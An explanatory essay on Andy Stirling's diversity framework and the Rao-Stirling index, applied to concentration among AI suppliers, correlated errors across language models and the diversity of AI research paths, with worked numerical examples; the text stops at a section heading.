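# Andy Stirling's diversity framework applied to AI concentration, model similarity and research paths

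## Why Stirling values diversity, and what he means by it

Andy Stirling is a British scholar of science and technology policy, now an emeritus professor at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex. His work on diversity concerns how far people choosing among technologies should back the option that looks best, and how far they should spread money and effort over several. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), Stirling set out a way to describe the diversity of any collection of things, from habitats in a landscape to power stations on a grid, and to weigh that diversity against performance.

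The framework grew out of an argument about British electricity. In the early 1990s, supporters of government intervention in the industry argued mainly from the need for diversity, although nobody had a formal account of what the word meant or how much the country should pay for it. Stirling criticised this gap in *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (1994). He warned that such a vague term invites special pleading, and he tried to infer the price the government implicitly put on diversity from its decisions. He gave the fullest version of his reasoning in a long 1998 working paper, *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*.

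AI raises the same choice in at least three places: the companies that sell AI models, the models that people and institutions rely on, and the research paths, meaning lines of work that pursue AI by different sets of methods. In an essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger think economic forces may be narrowing the range of research paths. One of the three can be diverse while another is not, since several companies can sell models that make the same mistakes.

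Stirling himself appears not to have applied his framework to concentration, model similarity or research paths in AI; other people have made the applications to AI. In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) he names machine learning once, in a list of favoured technologies that people treat as ends in themselves. In a podcast interview for the University of Stavanger (2026) he mentions AI as one of the ways the world ends in films.

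### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Stirling's case for diversity starts from how little people know when they commit to a technology. They may not be able to list the possible outcomes or say how likely each one is. His examples come from chemicals, food and energy, but each state of knowledge he describes has a counterpart in AI.

When people can do both, Stirling calls the situation *risk*. Airline accident statistics are one example. Another is a spam filter working on mail that changes little from month to month, because its operator can count how often it blocks a genuine message and expect much the same rate next month. *Uncertainty*, in the strict sense he takes from the economist Frank Knight, means that the outcomes are clear but nobody has a credible basis for their probabilities. For example, criminals either will or won't use a newly released AI model to shut down a particular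 hospital within a year, but there is no long run of comparable releases from which to estimate a frequency.

*Ambiguity* is disagreement about which outcomes matter, how to classify them, and what counts as a harm. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a patient's medication, some people see a safeguard and others see a harm, and counting refusals won't settle the disagreement. Stirling describes such disputes in *Towards Innovation Democracy?* (2014) as a clash of "contradictory certainties".

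The remaining condition is *ignorance*, in which nobody can fully characterise either the possible outcomes or their probabilities. When industry adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in aerosols and refrigerators, regulators had not thought of damage to the ozone layer, so they had never judged how likely it was. A milder example came in the early 2010s, when researchers discovered that image recognition systems could completely mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, a failure few developers had thought to test for.

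The usual method for choosing under incomplete knowledge is to compute an expected value. The analyst lists the outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. Suppose technology A has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 50, for an expected value of 85, while technology B yields a sure 70. The analyst would choose A. Now add an outcome that nobody listed, a 2 per cent chance that A causes a loss of 1,000, and shrink the other probabilities proportionally to make room for it. A's expected value drops to about 63, below B's. Under ignorance nobody can make that correction, because nobody knows what the missing outcome is, how bad it would be or how likely it is. Putting everything on B doesn't solve the problem, since B may have unlisted outcomes too. More cautious rules, such as picking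 the option with the least bad worst case, fail for the same reason, because they also need a complete list of outcomes.

Even with a complete list, the calculations can be unreliable. In *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010), Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them reported tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. A reader could have used them to defend almost any ranking of the technologies.

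A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and doesn't need recorded frequencies, will answer that the analyst can always reserve some probability for "something else". But the analyst must then say how bad something else would be, and why it is more likely for A than for B. Stirling objects that slightly different and equally reasonable inputs can give radically different answers. His objection seems right for a technology with no track record, but much less so for one with decades of use.

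His alternative is to put less effort into describing the future and more into describing the options, whose features are easier to establish, and to spread resources over options that differ from one another. If a surprise ruins one option, some of the others will then probably survive. The argument's weakness is that, under ignorance, nobody can be sure that two options that look different do not share a hidden fault, so diversity improves the odds that some survive but does not guarantee it.

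### How a technology becomes hard to leave

Ignorance matters more because people often can't drop a technology once they discover its faults, or can do so only with great difficulty. Stirling calls this *lock-in*, and he takes his explanation of it from economists of technology, chiefly Brian Arthur, Paul David and Robin Cowan.

A technology may gain an early lead through chance, through a firm that sells at a loss to win customers, or through one powerful buyer, as when the US Navy influenced the design of early nuclear reactors. Adoption then makes the leading technology more attractive, because makers learn by building it, users learn by using it, and compatible products and standards develop around it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

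Cowan distinguishes "hares", technologies that start well and improve slowly, from "tortoises", which start badly and could improve a great deal. In an invented example, the hare is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while the tortoise starts at 8 and gains 0.3. Each new user picks whichever is worth more at the time. The first picks the hare, and so does everyone afterwards, because the tortoise never gets the users it needs to improve. After a hundred adoptions the hare is worth 20, but the tortoise would have been worth 38 with the same number of users.

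Meanwhile the alternatives lose their investors and specialists, so when faults finally appear there is little to switch to. Stirling lists asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs among the cases where people recognised the harm late, after serious damage to health or the environment and at heavy cost to the firms that had persisted.

Stirling's historical examples of lock-in, which include the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS videotape and the light-water nuclear reactor, are more contested than the mechanism. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the cases and the theory, and Stirling concedes that no single case is conclusive, since each rests on a guess about how good an abandoned alternative would have become. One of their objections is that an investor who foresees that a slow starter will prove better can profit by subsidising its first users. That objection has force where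 somebody does foresee this, but under ignorance there may be no such investor. Stirling needs only to claim that a market *can* settle on the worse option and stay there.

### Four reasons for diversity

Stirling gives four reasons for keeping several options going. Two of them are that diversity hedges against ignorance and that it limits lock-in, because a society that has maintained alternatives can switch to one of them when its preferred option disappoints.

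Diversity may also foster innovation, since new ideas often arise where people from different traditions meet. Stirling cites research that links the growth of cities to the range of their industries. This link is a correlation, and he qualifies the point with work by the sociologists Gernot Grabher and David Stark. Groups with no contact cannot exchange ideas, densely connected groups become alike, and too much "noisy" diversity can keep good ideas from prevailing. The benefit seems to depend on loose contact among groups that stay different.

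The fourth reason is that diversity can accommodate people whose values differ. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into one social ranking can meet a short list of apparently reasonable conditions. Stirling concludes that no analysis, however thorough, can identify the best technology for society. A mixed portfolio can still contain something that each group considers best. This works better for people who want their own option included than for people who want another option excluded. Someone who finds nuclear power intolerable, for example, gains little if wind turbines are built as well.

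Stirling distinguishes his idea of diversity from portfolio theory, which investors use to diversify. They measure how the returns on different assets have moved together in the past, called covariance, and look for mixtures whose ups and downs cancel out. This is useful for shares with long price records, though even there Stirling calls some of the assumptions "heroic". A new technology has no such record. Even two fuels whose prices have moved independently for twenty years may depend on the same pipeline or regulator, and past prices will not reveal a shock that has never occurred. Stirling argues that measuring diversity by covariance treats ignorance as if it were risk. He looks instead at how the options differ in their design, fuel, geography and institutions. This approach captures more than covariance does, but it relies on judgement instead of measurement at a crucial point.

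### Variety, balance and disparity

Biologists, economists and archaeologists all measure diversity, but they define it differently. Stirling argued in 2007 that their definitions combine just three properties. *Variety* is the number of types. *Balance* is how evenly the system is divided among those types. *Disparity* is how different the types are from one another. If any one of these rises while the other two stay fixed, diversity rises.

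The most common shortcut is to count types, and Stirling gives two examples of how this misleads. A community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that runs in equal parts on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one split equally among coal, nuclear power and renewables, even though it has four types rather than three. Lignite and brown coal are two names for much the same fuel, so anyone can raise a system's variety by splitting one category into two. Similarly, "renewables" counts as one type or as half a dozen, depending on whether the analyst separates wind, solar, hydro and tidal power. Measuring either variety or balance therefore requires deciding which differences matter.

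Disparity, like variety and balance, is necessary for diversity but not sufficient. Stirling thinks one might reasonably judge a system of three very different energy sources, one of which supplies 90 per cent of the power, to be less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources. His 1998 paper gives a more extreme example, a market in which one product holds 99 per cent and three others divide the remainder. A measure based only on which types exist and how different they are would give that market the same score as one split equally among the four products. Variety is necessary because a system with a single type has no diversity.

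Researchers on AI data have since taken up the scheme, and their examples isolate the properties more cleanly than Stirling's do. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) compares a community of five bird species and five insect species with one of ten insect species. Both have a variety of ten, but the first has more disparity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) uses artificial datasets that change one property at a time. The researchers first raised the number of categories from 10 to 50 with equal shares. They then kept 50 categories and skewed the shares, and finally kept 50 equal categories and varied the number of broader groups they belonged to. Both papers concern the contents of datasets, not suppliers or research paths.

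Disparity is the hardest of the three properties to measure. Biologists can often base it on an evolutionary tree, but no such tree exists for power stations or computer programs, and two informed people may disagree about whether a difference in fuel matters more than a difference in ownership. Stirling writes that disparity, "like beauty, is ultimately in the eye of the beholder". He wants analysts to state their judgements openly and show how other people's judgements would change the result.

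### Stirling's warnings

Stirling is wary of how people use the word "diversity". Diversity is a property of a whole system, not of any single option. A nuclear power station or a wind farm may increase or reduce the diversity of a grid, depending on what the grid already contains. Yet advocates regularly speak as if diversity were a merit of the particular option they are promoting.

Stirling suggests that people use diversity to argue for options that are weak on other grounds because everybody approves of it. He had seen it used this way for British nuclear power when the government privatised electricity around 1990. In 2014 he wrote of diversity as a "fig leaf" for choices that have little to recommend them but have powerful backers, whose last argument is that "we must do everything". No society can pursue every option, and deciding which ones to leave out is political.

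Diversity nearly always has drawbacks as well. Deliberately diversifying means, by definition, giving resources to options one rates below the best. Producing less of each technology loses economies of scale, and mixing designs loses the benefits of a common standard. Diversity can also raise the cost of doing business and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Stirling cites an example from nuclear power that goes against his own sympathies. France built its reactors to standardised designs and did better than the United States, which built many different ones. Keeping options open is also worthless to an organisation that cannot learn from them.

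Stirling wants people to decide how much performance they would give up for diversity, rather than to seek as much diversity as possible. His formula represents this decision with a single number, the diversity weight. The more confident people are in their forecasts of how each option will perform, the less performance they should be willing to give up.

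## Measuring diversity and weighing it against performance

### The Rao-Stirling index

Stirling wanted one formula that would take account of variety, balance and disparity together. The one he chose compares every type in a system with every other type:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here i and j stand for two different types, such as two suppliers or two research paths. Their shares of the system are pᵢ and pⱼ, and the shares of all the types add up to 1. The distance dᵢⱼ measures how different the two types are. The sign Σ means adding up the products for all pairs, counting each pair once. Researchers usually call D the Rao-Stirling index, because the statistician C. R. Rao had derived the same idea in 1982. Stirling learned of this only after a journal had accepted his paper. Some later papers count each pair in both orders, which doubles every score but doesn't change the rankings.

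In an invented example, one market has ten AI suppliers with equal shares and very similar models, so that every pair is at a distance of 0.1. Ten suppliers make 45 pairs, each pair contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and D is 0.045. Another market has only three suppliers, also with equal shares, but every pair is at a distance of 0.6. Each of the three pairs contributes about 0.067, and D is 0.2. By this measure, the market with three suppliers is more than four times as diverse. Adding more suppliers of the same kind to the larger market would hardly raise D, which stays below 0.05 for any number of suppliers when every pair is at a distance of 0.1.

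To find the distances, Stirling lists the attributes on which the options might differ, scores every option on each attribute, and weights the attributes by importance. An option's weighted scores are the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two options is the straight-line distance between their points. In an illustration based on British electricity, he scored 29 options on 20 attributes. He gave the most weight to whether an option is centralised, twice as much as to whether it burns fossil fuel. Coal and nuclear stations are both centralised, so somebody who cared more about fossil fuel would have placed them further apart.

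The distance between two AI suppliers also depends on how an analyst weights their attributes, and two analysts can reach different distances without either being mistaken. If two suppliers work in the same country and train on the same data but rent their computers from different companies, an analyst who weights these three attributes equally, and scales distances so that complete difference equals 1, will place them 0.58 apart. An analyst who gives no weight to the computer provider will place them at 0.

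This is why Stirling calls D a heuristic and not an index. He uses "index" for a measure that is supposed to give a system's diversity unconditionally, and "heuristic" for an explicit procedure for finding out how the answer changes with the assumptions. D works as an index for one person with settled views about attributes and weights. When people disagree, the useful result is the whole set of scores, with the assumptions behind each.

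Stirling also gives a more general form, in which analysts can change how much the distances and the shares count:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼᵅ (pᵢ pⱼ)ᵝ

An exponent of 1 leaves a quantity unchanged, while an exponent of 0 turns it into 1, so it no longer affects the result. The four combinations give these results for the two invented markets.

| α | β | What the sum adds up | Property it is meant to capture | Ten similar suppliers | Three different suppliers |
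|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the pairs | variety | 45 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | products of shares | balance | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | distances | disparity | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | distances times shares | diversity (D) | 0.045 | 0.2 |

The ten suppliers score higher on variety, balance and disparity, yet lower on diversity, because the balance and disparity rows don't isolate those properties. Both markets are perfectly even, and the ten suppliers are much more alike than those in the other market, but they form more pairs, so their sums are larger. Stirling's table also describes the two rows more accurately, as "balance-weighted variety" and "disparity-weighted variety".

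### What concentration measures leave out

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. For three suppliers with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a market, it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, or 4,600 if one squares the percentages, as American competition authorities do. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equally sized suppliers would produce the same concentration. Here it is 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

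Neither the HHI nor the effective number of suppliers includes distances. The ten similar suppliers have an HHI of 0.1 and an effective number of 10, while the three different ones have 0.33 and 3, so both measures rank the two markets in the opposite order from D. If every distance equals 1, D equals (1 − HHI)/2. Anyone who judges diversity by the HHI alone is therefore assuming that every supplier is completely different from every other.

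Assuming that all categories are equally different sometimes does little harm. *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications* (2014) followed 419 American patents for one kind of solar cell from 1975 to 2012. The diversity of their technical categories rose and fell in cycles, and the categories' shares alone reproduced the pattern. Including the distances between categories only made the cycles shallower. The assumption is riskier with AI suppliers, because the dispute is often about how similar their models are.

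An effective number can also include distances. Rousseau (2023), in *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinarity, and diversity*, describes a version that he and two colleagues proposed in 2016 for measuring how many disciplines a journal draws on. When D counts each pair once, this number equals 1/(1 − 2D). By this measure, the ten similar suppliers are equivalent to 1.1 completely different ones, and the three different suppliers are equivalent to 1.7. These numbers are easier to interpret than the D values of 0.045 and 0.2.

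### Adding performance

D takes no account of how good the options are. To bring that in, Stirling defines the value of a whole system as the average performance of its parts plus its diversity multiplied by a diversity weight, δ. With both exponents set to 1, the formula is:

V = Σ pᵢ sᵢ + δ Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ ιᵢⱼ

The symbol sᵢ is the performance score of option i. If several criteria matter, such as cost and safety, it is the weighted total of the option's scores on them. The last symbol, ιᵢⱼ, is an interaction term that is normally 1. The analyst can raise it for two options that work well together or lower it for two that interfere with each other. In an invented landscape example, Stirling set it at 1.2 for woodland and intensive grazing.

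The interaction term multiplies the distance between two options, so it has no effect when they are identical, however well they work together. An analyst can't use it to represent what France gained by building the same reactor many times. The analyst has to include those savings in the performance scores, as Stirling did in his electricity illustration by letting the costs of some options fall as their shares grew.

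A second invented example shows the whole formula at work. A funder is dividing money between a leading research path that scores 1.0 for performance and an alternative that scores 0.6. Their distance is 0.9 and there is no special interaction. If the alternative gets a share x, the value of the portfolio is:

V = 1.0(1 − x) + 0.6x + δ × 0.9 × x(1 − x)

Moving money to the alternative lowers performance by 0.4 per unit moved. The first small amount also adds diversity worth 0.9δ per unit, so the alternative should get money only if δ is greater than 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Each further amount adds less diversity than the one before, so above that threshold the best share for the alternative is ½ − 0.22/δ. This is 28 per cent when δ is 1 and 39 per cent when δ is 2, and it always stays below half. When δ is 1, average performance falls from 1.0 to 0.89.

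The answer depends just as heavily on the distance between the two paths. If a critic argues that they share more methods than they appear to, and halves the distance to 0.45 while keeping δ at 1, the best share for the alternative drops from 28 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The formula doesn't set δ, which can take any value from zero to infinity. A value of 1 is not neutral, because scoring performance out of 100 instead of out of 1 would require a δ a hundred times as large to produce the same portfolio. Stirling calculates the best mix at every level of δ, rather than looking for a correct value, and plots the results so that people can see which mix each level would commit them to. People can also infer δ from a decision. A funder who gives the alternative 10 per cent is behaving as if δ were about 0.56, and others can ask whether the funder intends that.

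The formula makes the judgement visible, but it is still a judgement. Someone who has already decided that a favourite project should get 39 per cent can set δ to 2 and present the result as a calculation.

### Testing the formula

Stirling set out ten requirements for a measure of diversity. He argued that D clearly meets seven, that whether it meets an eighth, simplicity, is a matter of opinion, and that the exponents and the value formula address the other two.

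Most of this is correct. D is zero when there is only one type, because there are no pairs, and when all the types are identical, because every distance is zero. When all types have equal shares and are equally far apart, D rises with each type added. It can accommodate any view about which differences matter, because it works with any set of distances. It is hard to imagine a simpler formula that covers all three properties. The exponents let analysts change the emphasis, though clumsily, and the value formula combines diversity with performance.

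Stirling also requires D to rise with the total disparity among the types. D meets this requirement if some distances grow and none shrinks. But if two rare types move apart while the two largest move closer together, D can fall even though total disparity rises.

D, unlike the HHI, meets the requirement that relabelling should make no difference. If a supplier starts selling the same model under two brand names, the HHI falls as though the market had become less concentrated, but D stays the same because the distance between the two brands is zero. This also solves the problem of lignite and brown coal, provided the analyst recognises that they are the same thing.

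D fails the balance requirement, under which diversity should rise as shares become more even and peak when they are equal, provided the number of types and the distances between them stay fixed. For example, suppose that AI models A and B are identical and that C is at a distance of 1 from both. If each has a third of the total, D is 0.22. If C has half and A and B have a quarter each, D rises to 0.25, its maximum. D stays at 0.25 however A and B divide their half, even if B's share is zero.

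Rousseau pointed out this failure in *The repeat rate* (2018). Pavoine and Bonsall (2009) had already proved a related result for biologists, that when the distances are fixed, the index can reach its maximum with fewer types and at several sets of shares.

When A and B are identical, D is right to favour giving half to C and half to A and B together. Any fault in A is also a fault in B, so there are only two distinct alternatives, and an even split between them gives the best protection. Stirling's requirements contradict each other here. If counting A and B as one option or two makes no difference, then a third each for A, B and C is the same as two thirds against one third, which is less even than half and half. Yet the requirement about balance ranks a third each above every other split. No formula can satisfy both requirements, and D rightly violates the one about balance.

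D is harder to defend when B lies between the other two. Suppose research path A learns everything from data, C relies on hand-written rules, and B combines the two methods. Let the distance from A to C be 1 and the distance from B to each of them 0.5. D is then highest when A and C get half each and the hybrid gets nothing. This is a defect in the formula, because a funder worried about ignorance has a good reason to keep the hybrid, which might survive a surprise that ruins both pure approaches.

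### Proposed replacements

The sociologist of science Loet Leydesdorff used the formula for a different purpose, measuring how widely patents or citations spread across fields. In *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018), he objected that D multiplies only a distance and a product of shares, and that "two factors cannot cover three concepts". He also disliked results such as Rotterdam's score of 0.80, level with Boston and ahead of Shanghai, when he and his colleagues compared the patents of twenty cities.

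Leydesdorff proposed measuring the three properties separately. His formula multiplied the proportion of possible categories that a city used by the average distance between those categories and by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one category has almost everything. Shanghai now came first with 0.74, and Rotterdam fell to 0.15.

This success is less impressive than it looks. Multiplying by the Gini coefficient rewards *uneven* portfolios, and Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018) replaced it with 1 minus the Gini coefficient in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*. The original scores for the twenty cities also had a correlation of 0.99 with variety alone, so counting the categories would have produced nearly the same ranking.

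Rousseau raised three objections to the corrected formula. The analyst must know how many categories are possible, the analyst cannot read the scores as effective numbers, and the formula uses only the total of the distances, regardless of which types are far apart. The third objection matters most for AI. Suppose two suppliers each have 45 per cent of a market and a third has 10 per cent. One pair of suppliers is at a distance of 0.1 and the other two pairs are at 0.9. If the two big suppliers are the similar pair, D is 0.10. If the small supplier resembles one of the big ones instead, D is 0.23. The formula of Leydesdorff and colleagues gives both markets the same score, although 90 per cent of the first depends on models that are almost alike.

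Leydesdorff and his colleagues revised their formula in reply, and in 2023 Rousseau corrected it again, along with his own earlier view that the Gini coefficient was a perfect measure of balance. With two types, 1 minus the Gini coefficient can't fall below a half, and with ten it can't fall below a tenth, so it still depends on variety. He suggested rescaling it or using another measure of evenness that runs from 0 to 1 for any number of types, but he did not claim to have found the final answer.

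These replacements meet the requirement about balance, so they must fail the one about relabelling. Suppose only two of ten possible suppliers exist, with equal shares and a distance of 1 between them. If one of them splits its sales equally between two brand names for the same model, the score from the corrected formula of Leydesdorff and colleagues drops from 0.20 to 0.17, although users have the same models as before. The replacements may suit people who want to know how evenly citations spread across established fields, but D is better for hedging against faults that several models share.

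Another objection to both D and the replacements is that they compare types only two at a time. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (Van Dam, 2019) illustrates this with sets of three five-letter words. If every pair has one letter in common, D is 4/15, whether all three words contain the same letter or each pair shares a different one. The difference could matter for AI, because a fault in a dataset used to train all three models can affect all of them, whereas if each pair shares a different dataset, a fault in one dataset can affect only two. Van Dam concludes that a measure should reflect the overlap across the whole collection.

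### Use in AI research

Researchers who study AI have taken up Stirling's three properties more readily than his formula, D. The clearest evidence is *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, which collected 308 papers published between 2019 and July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles. Of these, 188 measured diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. The survey sorted the measures by Stirling's properties but set D aside, citing the criticisms by Rousseau and Leydesdorff.

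About half of the measures did not fit the three properties. A common example, used in 43 papers, is the number of distinct words divided by the length of the text. Other measures compare a text with a reference collection, which shows how far the two differ, not how diverse either is. The poor fit is therefore not necessarily a fault in Stirling's scheme, and the researchers suggest that some of these measures may capture something other than diversity. Among the measures that did fit, the most common were counting types (78 papers) and averaging the distances between them (52 papers). Only three papers measured balance by itself, and none combined disparity with variety or balance, as D does.

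*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* presents a benchmark that tests whether such measures respond to the properties at all. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The researchers applied 21 embedding-based measures to their datasets, which varied one property at a time, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order.

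Six measures did this almost perfectly for all three properties on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. No measure responded to only one property on either kind of data. Disparity was the hardest to detect. The best measure overall was Graph Entropy, which builds a network out of the texts and summarises its structure. Its correlation with the correct order averaged 0.88 (1 would be perfect) on the Wikipedia sentences. The results also depended on the choice of embedding, much as Stirling's distances depend on the attributes the analyst selects. With an embedding that represents writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in subject.

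The average distance between texts is the most widely used of the 21 measures, but its correlation on the Wikipedia sentences was about half what it had been on artificial data, and the researchers advise against using it. The finding also applies to D when every text counts as a separate type with an equal share, because D is then almost exactly half the average distance and ranks datasets of the same size in the same order. This is evidence against using D on texts that nobody has sorted into types. The benchmark gave its measures no information about types, so it did not test D in the form that Stirling intended.

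## Concentration among AI suppliers and similarity among AI models

### How concentrated the industry is

A buyer who does not want to depend on one AI company needs to know how many companies there are and how evenly they share the business, which Stirling calls variety and balance. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence on both. It does not use Stirling's framework, but the HHI it reports depends on both properties.

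The researchers started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google month by month for news of their deals from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network contained 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links, such as investments, partnerships and supply contracts. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error and could not check the sources for the other four. They then measured concentration among the companies in the network.

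| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Effective number | Relationships held by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 | 84.6% |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 | 85.5% |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 | 71.1% |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 | 80.0% |

The 1,204 companies that deal in AI models have an HHI of 0.036, which makes them as concentrated as about 28 equal companies. This is 360 on the American scale, and under the 2023 American merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800. But these figures are based on relationships rather than revenue, so a small pilot project and a contract worth billions can each count once in a month. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue shares would show more concentration. The 1,204 companies also include customers and investors, so 28 is not the effective number of model suppliers.

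They also conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, but not all their measures support this. The Gini coefficient and the share held by the top tenth rose overall, after a fall in 2023. But the effective number also rose, which indicates less concentration. The Gini coefficient and the effective number can both rise when many small companies enter. Suppose four equal companies share a market and forty newcomers take 20 per cent of it between them. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.71 because most companies are now tiny, while the effective number rises from 4 to about 6 because each original company's share falls from 25 to 20 per cent. In Stirling's terms, variety has increased and balance has worsened.

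Downloads reflect actual use more closely than deals do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models that anyone can run, from June 2020 to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together once accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Concentration, measured by the HHI, fell as their share shrank, then rose again in 2025 as users turned to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The data exclude models that companies offer only through their own services.

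Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any developer, at 16.4 per cent. This group repackages other developers' models so that they run more easily. Counting such a group as a separate supplier can lower the HHI, just as counting a second brand name for the same model does. Longpre and colleagues avoid this in some of their results by crediting the original developer.

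### Shared algorithms and shared mistakes

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. Researchers borrow the farming term *monoculture* to describe AI when many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began the formal argument by showing that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens and even when it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

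In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. In an invented example, one of three candidates is good and the other two are poor. Each firm's evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 25 per cent. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 58 per cent of the time, second 21 per cent and third 21 per cent.

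If both firms use their own evaluators, each has a 40.6 per cent chance of hiring the good candidate. A firm that adopts the algorithm alone raises its chance to 46.1 per cent. Its rival then does better by adopting it too, which leaves both at 39.5 per cent, below where they started. Neither firm switches back, because doing so alone would lower its chance to 38.1 per cent. The firms have lost the benefit of a second opinion, because when the shared ranking puts the good candidate last, both miss her.

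Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect. The proof needs two conditions. A firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. And when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must on average be better than that list's second choice.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem, because their models may have *correlated errors*, which coincide more often than independent errors would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The first came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on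 average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which offered ten choices, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture, which the researchers could identify only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more too, even when their developers and architectures differed, which suggests that suppliers' models may become more alike as they improve. One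 model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

### Turning shared errors into distances

Kim and colleagues' agreement rates could supply the distances needed to calculate Stirling's index, D, though they neither used the index nor proposed this step. For example, the distance could be 0 for two models that always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 1 for two that agree only as often as chance predicts. On HELM, models disagreed 40 per cent of the time when both were wrong, against 67 per cent by chance, so their average distance is 0.6. Ten equal suppliers at that distance from one another would have a D of 0.27, equivalent to only 2.2 completely different suppliers. Adding more suppliers of this kind would never raise the equivalent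 number above 2.5.

These distances don't account for how often both models fail. If two models each make one mistake in a million answers, it hardly matters that their mistakes are identical. The distances also count two different wrong answers as diversity, although a backup model doesn't help if it is wrong too.

Stirling would also object to measuring similarity by agreement on old test questions. He rejected covariance as a measure of diversity because past movements cannot reveal a shock that has never occurred, and agreement on old questions has the same limitation. He would look at attributes such as training data, architecture and ownership. Yet the attributes that Kim and colleagues examined, together with accuracy, explained only 34 to 62 per cent of the variation in agreement, and no list of attributes would have identified the Google and Writer models as similar. It seems sensible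 to calculate D separately with each kind of distance and see whether the ranking of options changes.

### How much agreement is too much

Whether a 60 per cent agreement rate is surprising depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that random guessing is too simple a comparison because it ignores the difficulty of the questions. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) Suppose a test is half easy questions, which each of two models gets right 90 per cent of the time, and half hard ones, which each gets right 10 per cent of the time. An analyst who knew only that each model is right half the time overall would expect both to be right or both wrong on 50 per cent of questions. The actual figure is 82 per cent, even if the models' errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

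Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They applied it to each answer choice separately to account for especially tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained on the Hugging Face data, where the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

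The choice of models also affected the result. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, and their correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. If every model in a sample fails on the same questions, the method counts those questions as hard. This makes monoculture most difficult to detect when it is most complete. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether HELM contains little monoculture or too much to measure. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

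If a hospital's main model and backup both misread a difficult scan, the backup has failed as a hedge, regardless of the cause or the statistical baseline. The cause matters when the hospital decides what to do next. If any model would misread the scan, buying from a third supplier would waste money, but if the two models failed because they learned from the same images, a model with different training data might help.

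### Two tests of the consequences

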